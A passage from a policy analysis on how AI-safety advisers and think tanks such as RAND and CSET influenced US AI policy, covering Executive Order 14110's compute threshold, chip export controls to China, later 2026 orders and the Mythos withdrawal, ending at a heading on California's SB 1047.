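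The attacks may also make advisers less open. Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian complained in 2023 that the network hid where its people came from. An adviser who discloses a link with effective altruism now gives opponents something to use against her, but hiding the link would hurt her more if they found out. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, has decided to be more open. Its head, Zachary Robinson, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that people were curious about the movement and that it was growing again. He risks less by being open than an adviser who wants a job in a Republican office.

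### Concentrated money

Two months before the attacks, Leicht had warned in *The Flood* that AI safety's own money could provoke a backlash. He expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when their firms went public, and to want to spend some of that wealth on politics. Only a handful of organisations in Washington were ready to take the money, and most used similar tactics. He wrote that if donations flowed "too narrowly and visibly", they would galvanise opponents and might even "burn the entire issue area". He had already seen heavy spending by industry lead some candidates to stop talking about AI.

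His example was the draft framework for frontier AI that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would have strengthened federal rules but preempted many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it because of the preemption, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, doubts it would have passed anyway. He worries more about the next politician who cares about safety but disagrees with the main groups on something else, and may decide that working on AI isn't worth the trouble. Trahan and Obernolte were not put off, since both signed the letter to House leaders in September, but they already worked on AI, whereas Leicht was worried about people who hadn't started.

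Leicht wants donors to fund a wider range of groups, including some that can talk to Republicans. The events of September support him only in part. Trump's allies attacked old friendships, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange and concern for shrimp, and they could have made the same attacks even if safety donors had spread their money more widely. A wider range of donors could give lawmakers other places to get advice when one network becomes a political liability. It would also make charges like the Stanford Review's harder to make.

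Horizon has moved some way in this direction. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave 39 per cent of it. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for other donors, so it isn't clear how many people are behind the total. The Washington Examiner put effective altruism in the headline even though it knew that Horizon had other donors and that more of Horizon's congressional fellows had worked for Republicans than for Democrats.

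## RAND and the 2023 US executive order on AI

RAND's influence is easier to trace than that of Horizon, which had money from the same donor. In June 2023, RAND's chief executive suggested to Congress a numerical threshold for a reporting rule, and by the end of October the same number was in a presidential order. No public record connects a Horizon fellow to the wording of a law.

### From a private draft to the Senate

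Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. In April 2023 he sketched a plan for Congress to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI by requiring licences for it. He emailed the plan to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups that eBay's founder established, and told them he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that he called it "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and explained that the document wasn't final.

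Advisers routinely share unfinished drafts. But the secrecy meant that staffers couldn't look up what critics thought of the plan.

Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and a former Biden official, made part of the case publicly that June, when he gave the House Science Committee five options. The last included requiring companies to report very large computing clusters, training runs and trained models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers.

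Alstott (2023) went further in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee that September. Two of his six recommendations concerned companies that make genetic material to order, and another would have let AI developers share safety problems without fear of penalty. The other three dealt with frontier AI. He wanted independent experts to assess each frontier model before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Developers might have to hold back a model that failed.

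### What the order required

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a general-purpose model that was very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control.

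Companies had to disclose their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how the weights were protected from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds. Companies also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the government wrote guidance on testing, this meant any tests the company had run relating to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing events, or whether the model could copy itself.

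| Subject | Alstott's recommendation | The order's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large computing clusters | Owners report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large runs | Owners report their location and computing power; Commerce proposes rules on foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Theft of models | Developers must maintain security procedures | Developers report what procedures they have |
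| Dangerous models | Independent assessment, with the option of holding a model back | Developers report their own test results |

The order therefore covered the models that Alstott wanted it to cover but left out most of the measures he wanted. The reporting rule did not let officials stop a training run or a release.

### RAND's share of the order

Accounts differ on how much of this came from RAND. According to the Washington Examiner, Matheny claimed at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had contributed to new export controls and to a major step the White House was due to take the following week. He didn't name the executive order, but the timing is consistent with it.

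In December, Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had played a larger role, giving the White House "substantial" written drafts and being particularly involved in Section 4, which contains the reporting rule. Senator Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on that article when he wrote to RAND the following September to demand details. He also claimed that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. This overstated the match, because Alstott had recommended independent assessment and the order required self-reporting instead.

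RAND's spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, RAND says Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but its researchers supplied expertise and analysis when policymakers asked. These accounts are compatible, because Alstott could have written long drafts at the White House's request while Matheny wrote none.

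If officials did ask, they already wanted a policy of roughly this kind. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, led the order's creation (*The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*). According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), the White House also had its own AI specialists, including Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had hired while working there. So the White House would very probably have issued an AI order without RAND, and the order might well have included some reporting rule.

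RAND has a stronger claim to the figure of 10^26 operations, which Matheny had publicly proposed for almost the same purpose four months earlier. But 10^26 was the first power of ten above the computation used to train the largest existing models, so another expert could have chosen it independently. The drafts would help settle this, particularly if they showed which clauses officials had requested and which RAND had added.

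RAND's spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Politico that Open Philanthropy's grants did not affect RAND's recommendations about long-term AI dangers. Matheny was also one of five trustees on a body that oversees Anthropic. Hiday said that this post had been reviewed for conflicts of interest, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".

RAND also points to the rigorous quality checks on its research, but these apply to research publications. A note in Alstott's testimony states that the testimony is not a research publication, although RAND's witnesses routinely draw on its research. A senator could easily have missed the distinction. Even if RAND's rules on funders worked perfectly, Congress may still have heard one researcher's judgement under RAND's well-known name.

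### Which models the threshold caught

The order set temporary thresholds for Commerce to use until the department wrote its own definition. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second.

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters that it had trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. This was less than 40 per cent of the threshold, though the model was one of the largest openly available at the time. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would have slightly exceeded the threshold.

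A cluster at the order's limit could do 10^26 operations in 11.6 days if it ran at full speed, or in 29 days at a more realistic 40 per cent. It would contain about 100,000 chips if each did 10^15 operations a second, roughly what the best chips of 2023 could do. Alstott had suggested requiring reports on clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, so the order's limit was about ten times higher. A company with 30,000 of those chips could have stayed below the limit and still trained a reportable model in about 96 days at 40 per cent of full speed.

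Alstott had described the threshold of 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before". By his account, the rule covered no model that existed when Biden signed the order. It could still apply immediately, because companies had to report if they intended to train such a model. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. An American rule with that threshold would have covered Llama 3.1, which took almost four times that many operations to train.

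Models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A cluster at the order's limit could do that much computation in under 17 minutes. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that developers of these models had to report the same kinds of plans and precautions. A general chatbot trained on a great deal of biology still fell under the higher threshold, because biological sequences were not its primary training data.

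### Computation as a measure of danger

The main objection to such thresholds is that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and Heim (2024) accept much of this in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, even though Lennart Heim worked at RAND. They point out that computation doesn't track every risk, and that better algorithms could greatly reduce the amount an advanced model needs. If the requirement halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take a quarter as many in 2025, and its developer would not have to report it.

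Alstott testified to senators that existing models could already help terrorists and other nonstate actors cause a pandemic. If he was right, his threshold exempted every model he described. He could reply that later models would be more dangerous and that models already released can't be recalled, but then the 10^26 threshold is a guess about where unacceptable danger begins.

The case for counting operations is mostly practical. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that more computation has tended to produce more capable models, so it can serve as a rough proxy for capability. A company can also estimate the figure before training starts, but it can't test for dangerous abilities until the model exists. Pistillo and his co-authors would use the threshold as a first filter for closer scrutiny. The order used it in roughly this way, since crossing the threshold triggered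 reporting requirements, and Commerce could change the number without going back to the president.

An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of individual models, as the US already does with banks and insurers. A large company couldn't escape such a rule by training more efficiently, but a small company with a dangerous model might escape it unless the definition of "large" included that company.

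### Revocation, and what survived

Republicans attacked the order's legal basis long before they could repeal it. The reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president special powers over the supply of critical goods in a war or emergency. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member from South Carolina asked what test results had to do with defence production and called the rule "quite frankly, illegal". She cited attorneys general from 20 states who had written to the commerce secretary with a similar argument. In testimony to House members, Chilson (2024) also objected to the order's size, which was 88 times that of the median executive order.

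Trump campaigned on a promise to repeal the executive order and did so within hours of returning to the White House in January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued (Fortune, 2025). In April 2024, two RAND researchers had warned that a new president could overturn the order and had recommended that Congress consider something more permanent.

Some of the order's policies survived its revocation. The Commerce Department's AI testing body, founded under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, continued under a new name. By May 2026 it had agreed to evaluate some models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, according to Fortune (2026). California's SB 53, a state law of 2025, also uses the order's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. A president cannot revoke a state law by executive order, although Congress could preempt it.

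### The order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, then began planning its own oversight. Trump withdrew the first version of the new order in May, hours before he was due to sign it, over worries that it would slow American companies competing with China, according to Just Security. Officials had considered a 90-day review of new models, according to Mondaq, but the final order reduced this to 30 days.

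Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing. Biden's order had required companies to submit documents, while under Trump's they can volunteer access to the models themselves.

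The newer order also drops the count of operations. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models the order covers by using a classified test of their hacking ability. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls this a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, because it measures the danger directly. But the test measures only hacking ability, and companies can't calculate their own scores. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

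The scheme soon stopped being voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and a second model, Fable, from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited until July for approval of a wider release. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes Biden's rules as small by comparison. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion about licensing.

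The government was now holding back models, as Alstott had recommended in 2023, but without the independent assessment he had asked for or a published standard. RAND deserves little credit for this. Mythos alarmed officials who had shown no interest in RAND's earlier advice, and they would probably have reacted the same way if Alstott had never testified.

### Whether an order was the right route

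Matheny's number was in a signed executive order about four months after he presented it at a hearing, while Congress has still passed no such rule. If the realistic alternative was no federal rule, revoking the order only returned the country to where it would have been anyway, and in the meantime the government had a legal right to see the companies' test results.

The opposing argument is that the order turned a technical reporting rule into a Biden policy, which Republicans then had to oppose. Cruz's letter gives some idea of the damage. He described the order as a plan to control speech, called the government's safety standards "woke", and linked RAND's part in the order to its misinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security. Little of this criticism concerned computing clusters or stolen weights.

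The reporting rule was a few paragraphs in a long document that also covered discrimination and watermarks, among other subjects. Trump's 2026 order is three Federal Register pages long and deals mainly with security. A similarly narrow order in 2023 would have given Cruz less to attack, though Trump might have revoked it anyway because Biden had signed it. RAND's researchers could influence the reporting rule but not the provisions around it, which is a risk for anyone who drafts part of a large package.

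After the revocation, more than 16 months also passed before the next order, and Anthropic announced Mythos in that time. Biden's rule would have required the developer of any model above the threshold to report on its ability to find and exploit software flaws, the skill that later caused the alarm. Anthropic may have told officials just as much voluntarily, so it isn't clear how much warning they lost.

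None of this makes the order look like a mistake on RAND's part. Alstott had taken his plan to staffers of both parties before the White House acted, and he and Matheny both asked Congress for rules, but the order was what they could get. A stronger criticism would be that the order reduced the pressure on Congress to pass a law that could have outlasted Biden's presidency, but there is no sign that such a law was close.

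## US controls on selling AI chips to China

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order but kept most of Biden's limits on selling AI chips to China, which Biden had introduced a year before the order. Advisers also had a more direct part in the chip limits than in the order. Several people who had argued for export controls at a think tank later designed them in the White House.

### What the October 2022 rules covered

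On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell China the chips that train and run large AI models. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, so this was a ban in practice. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said it aimed to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had been more ambitious in a speech three weeks earlier, quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the US "must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

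The rules covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts these at 300 trillion operations a second and a connection to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second. The second limit singled out data-centre chips, thousands of which exchange data constantly to train one large model. Fast chips that work alone, such as those in games consoles, could still be sold to China. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both limits, and by one estimate Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China.

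Buyers who can't import chips will try to make them, so the rules also cut off American chip design software, chipmaking tools and parts for those tools. For processors, the tool ban applied to chips made at 16 nanometres and below, where lower numbers mean more advanced generations. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, only reached mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. The foreign direct product rule extended the controls to foreign goods that depend on American technology, so a factory in Taiwan couldn't supply the banned chips either.

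Earlier controls were meant to block sales to military buyers but not civilian ones. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military supercomputer centres. Shell companies bought the processors instead, and the centres' later machines still ran on Intel chips. The 2022 rules applied to every buyer in China, military or civilian, including American companies with data centres there.

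### The advice behind the rules

Two and a half years earlier, Khan and Flynn (2020) had argued for a ban on selling chipmaking tools to China in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. Both were researchers at CSET, the Georgetown think tank funded mainly by Open Philanthropy. Companies in the US, the Netherlands and Japan sold more than 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking tools, and China made about 2 per cent. They argued that if the three countries refused to sell, China would have to keep importing advanced chips, and democracies could then deny those chips to its army and surveillance agencies. They estimated that a ban would reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 per cent to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent after adjusting for quality.

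But they wanted to keep selling China finished chips for peaceful commercial use, because otherwise Chinese factories would start to replace the imports. CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* also recommended a ban on advanced tools but only targeted controls on chips. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* described the goal as keeping China dependent on imported chips. The October 2022 rules therefore followed CSET's published advice on tools but went against it on chips.

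By 2021 Saif Khan had joined the White House staff, where he helped to design the controls. His CSET colleagues Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Jason Matheny, the think tank's former director and later the head of RAND, had joined too. They worked in the White House science office and at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the policy. The Commerce Department, which has the legal power to issue export controls, was more reluctant.

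A Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026) describes the dispute inside the government. Treasury officials thought China would catch up whatever the US did. They preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, since a ban would push it to build its own. Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument in 2020. The Council's staff believed that AI improves steeply with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. They had a plan by late 2021. Biden took their side and had approved the controls by early 2022, according to The Wire China, but this dispute and industry lobbying helped to delay the rules until October. The proposal was ready when China's reaction to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan that August opened a policy window of the kind Kingdon described. One official said the reaction had "enabled us to pull the trigger".

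Former officials' descriptions of what these people did in their jobs are stronger evidence of influence than a list of placements. Gregory Allen of CSIS also names CSET as one of the two most influential outside bodies on the subject. The other was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and which also recommended controls.

None of this evidence shows that Biden's chip controls depended on CSET. Trump's first administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Dutch to withhold their best chipmaking tools from China. Republicans in Congress wanted tighter controls. The CSET group had instructions to start on tool controls even before Biden took office, so his team may well have hired them because they already shared its views.

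They probably most influenced how far the rules went and how soon. The Treasury and Commerce were both reluctant, so a less determined team might have settled for a ban on tools, or for limits that let a slower Nvidia chip through. If so, CSET's papers mattered less than its people, who went further in office than the papers had recommended.

### Redesigned chips and revised rules

The rules covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but were otherwise similar to its restricted products. Chinese companies could buy them legally until October 2023. Commerce then dropped the connection limit and, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains, began using performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. It also extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop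 resale to China.

Commerce had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused. Matheny may have had this revision in mind when he told RAND staff that month that their analyses had informed new export controls. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at Commerce under Biden, said officials had to keep updating the limits because the information behind them kept changing.

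Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

A week before leaving office, Biden's administration responded with the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers for chip sales and controlled the export of some AI models' weights. Nvidia called it a "200+ page regulatory morass". David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, also wanted it repealed. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion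 as Biden Exits* (2025).

The announcement may have opened a gap in the controls. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies might since have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A year after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance pointing out that sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad needed a licence under an older rule still in force. Advising a government to drop a rule can also do harm if nobody makes clear which older rules remain.

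Trump's administration banned Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, in 2025 and then, in August, agreed to let Nvidia sell it again in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then many of the staff who might have argued against this had gone. The administration had closed the Council's technology team, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had lost at least 30 per cent of the people who worked on export policy and licences. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, took his case directly to Trump. Trump later called the H20 "obsolete", which two analysts thought was similar to what Nvidia had been saying in private.

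In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, again in return for payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Since January 2026 Commerce has considered each application for such chips on its merits instead of presuming it will refuse. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists the conditions, including that the US has enough chips for itself, which was also the concern behind the GAIN AI Act.

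In November 2026 Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Days later Commerce tightened the controls again with the most recent change, a rule on remote access. A supplier of advanced chips now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power.

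The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at the maximum output of about 750 H100s. If each chip had a top speed of 10^15 operations a second and ran at 40 per cent of it, they would need more than ten years to do the 10^26 operations that Biden's AI order used as its threshold. A Chinese developer therefore can't rent enough in one place to train a frontier model without somebody getting a licence, while small customers are unaffected.

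The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed, and that data centres with large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Four years earlier, under Biden, the Treasury had been the most vocal opponent of strict controls.

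### Did the controls help Chinese chipmakers?

In September 2022, when only the ban on selling Nvidia's chips was public, critics predicted that it would help Chinese chip designers eventually compete with Nvidia. These designers had few customers because Nvidia's products were better, and they couldn't improve without customers. The critics said the ban would fund their development with revenue that would otherwise go to Nvidia. CSIS thought this reasoning was sound for a chip ban alone. The ban on selling chipmaking tools that followed in October was supposed to prevent this outcome, because Chinese designers would have orders but no factory able to fill them.

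Nvidia now says the prediction came true, and that the controls "enriched Huawei, without a single benefit in return". It has an obvious interest in saying so, since China provided 21 per cent of its revenue in 2022. That share fell to 13 per cent in 2024, although sales there almost tripled. But the Treasury, which had no commercial interest in chip sales, made a similar argument. A later CSIS study, *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, also concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's efforts to supply itself, and that they had made limited progress in constraining its AI and chip development.

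Greater effort by China to make its own chips doesn't necessarily mean it will make many more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than it needed. If those chips were as good as the best American ones of 2023, they would fill two clusters of the size that Biden's AI order required companies to report. Sacks disagreed, and complained that Biden's officials had wrongly assumed China couldn't make enough chips to export. Neither man was neutral, since Lutnick ran the department that enforces the controls and Sacks wanted to sell more American chips abroad. By April 2026 China appeared to be making some of the breakthroughs the controls were meant to block, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026).

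China was also trying to make its own chips long before 2022. Khan and Flynn reported in 2020 that its government planned to spend $150 billion on the industry over ten years and wanted independence by 2030. Trump's restrictions on Huawei had already given Chinese companies a reason to distrust American suppliers. At most, the controls sped up an effort already under way, and nobody can observe how fast it would have gone without them.

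The chip ban also gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but the tool ban makes it harder to serve them. The chip ban therefore backfires mainly to the extent that the tool ban fails. The tool ban did partly fail, because Chinese companies had stockpiled tools before October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan, which agreed to join the controls in January 2023, never went as far as the US wanted. Critics of the policy may therefore be describing the effects of a chip ban combined with a half-enforced tool ban. CSET had given priority to the tool controls and made the cooperation of allies a condition of success.

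### Did they slow Chinese AI?

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some tasks, such as designing web pages. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Moonshot itself said K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. A gap of that size is consistent both with a critic's claim that four years of controls produced a lead of only a few months and with a supporter's claim that the gap would have closed without them.

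Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, said in January 2026 that access to computing power remained one of China's key constraints, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026). Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls at the White House, told Congress that they were among the most powerful tools the US had in its technological competition with China (McGuire, 2025). Both men were defending their own work, so the behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports that data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more computing power to Chinese customers since October 2022, which suggests that those customers couldn't get enough at home.

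The renting also suggests how much computing power the controls had let through. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the first figure is right, foreign data centres would add about a third to what China has at home. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US doesn't allow into China. If he is correct, those models reveal very little about what Chinese developers could do without American chips.

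Smuggling is harder to measure than renting. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had written a report on smuggling, said anyone who believed Nvidia's account would have to be "totally uninformed". Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* mentions the discovery of B300s, an advanced type of Blackwell chip, in a data centre that China Telecom used. Such cases prove that chips get through, but they don't establish how many reach China in total.

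Critics also say that scarcity taught Chinese developers to train models efficiently, a skill they will keep even if they get all the chips they want. This is plausible, but the usual evidence for it is weak. Some Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, against about $4 for comparable American ones. Those are prices for using a model, so they depend on the seller's profit margin as well as on how efficiently the model was trained. American developers also save money by training efficiently, so they had a reason to learn the same methods.

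Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, could also explain part of China's progress. It gives a developer some of the benefit of computation that another company paid for, and chip controls don't prevent it. It is more useful for following the leaders than for overtaking them. If Chinese companies caught up mostly by distilling American models, they would have found a partial substitute for computing power, so a small gap wouldn't show that the controls had failed to limit how much computing power they had.

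Nobody can fully separate the effects of rented chips, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips, better methods and distillation, because the same companies probably used several of them at once. The controls probably made computing power scarcer in China than it would otherwise have been, and Chinese companies probably made up for much of the shortage. This favours the supporters' claim that the controls had an effect, but also the critics' doubts about how much of a lead they preserved.

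### Rivalry and retaliation

The controls hurt US relations with China, at least for a time. One observer called them "an act of war". China later restricted American access to critical minerals and rare earths, which many industries need. In May 2025, after China had suspended some rare earth exports, the US restricted sales of chip design software. It lifted those limits in July, when some of the exports resumed. By then the controls had become a bargaining tool. Matt Axelrod, who enforced them under Biden, pointed out that the US had always denied using them for economic leverage.

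It is less clear that the chip rules caused a lasting deterioration in US-China relations. The Carnegie Endowment lists three disputes behind the crisis of 2022: Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the chip rules. Nearly all contact between officials had stopped after Pelosi's visit, before the rules came out. Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali five weeks after they did and agreed to new talks on several subjects. Still, Sullivan had said publicly that the US wanted the largest possible lead, which gave Chinese officials good reason to believe they were in a race, whatever advisers on either side said.

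### The order to withdraw two American models

On 12 June 2026 Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off all access to the models that night (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*) because it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

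The government worried that a way to bypass the models' safeguards could have let users find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Two weeks later, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos again. He then withdrew the controls on both models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

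The US Commerce Department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence, a method that came partly from the chip controls. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China. Nvidia got a letter about its A100 and H100 chips in August 2022, six weeks before the public rules. A former Commerce official said the people who designed those rules took existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

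Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter relied on a regulation about foreign military intelligence and on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies. Congress passed that act during Trump's first term, so Commerce could have sent the same letter even if Biden had never restricted chip exports.

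Lutnick's order also went well beyond the chip rules. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had taken the view that remote use of software was not an export. The House had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it had none. The diffusion rule had covered model weights, but using a model over the internet doesn't give anyone its weights. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a licence requirement that applied to all foreigners regardless of country or purpose. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The November remote access rule took a more conventional approach, licensing the supply of chips to data centres.

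Officials had argued for months over the chip rules, but Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026). He added that AI companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order.

CSET's researchers deserve little of the credit or blame for this. Khan and Flynn wanted to keep dangerous technology from China's army while trade in ordinary chips continued, and their paper does not discuss stopping Americans from using an American model. Officials alarmed by Mythos had other ways to pressure Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already designated a supply chain risk in February. At most, the chip controls made export law a familiar tool for dealing with AI, and so the one officials used when they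 were in a hurry. When Commerce formally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026, it also removed the rule's control on model weights, so the next company whose model worries the government may again learn of its obligations from a private letter.

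## California's two attempts to regulate frontier AI

The 2023 AI order and the chip controls came from the executive branch, which could rewrite either without Congress. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wanted to put rules for frontier AI into a statute. California's legislature passed his first bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Advocacy groups helped with both bills, but before the second, Newsom also commissioned advice from a group of experts. The two bills therefore allow a rough comparison between advice from advocacy groups and advice the government commissions.

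### Who wrote SB 1047

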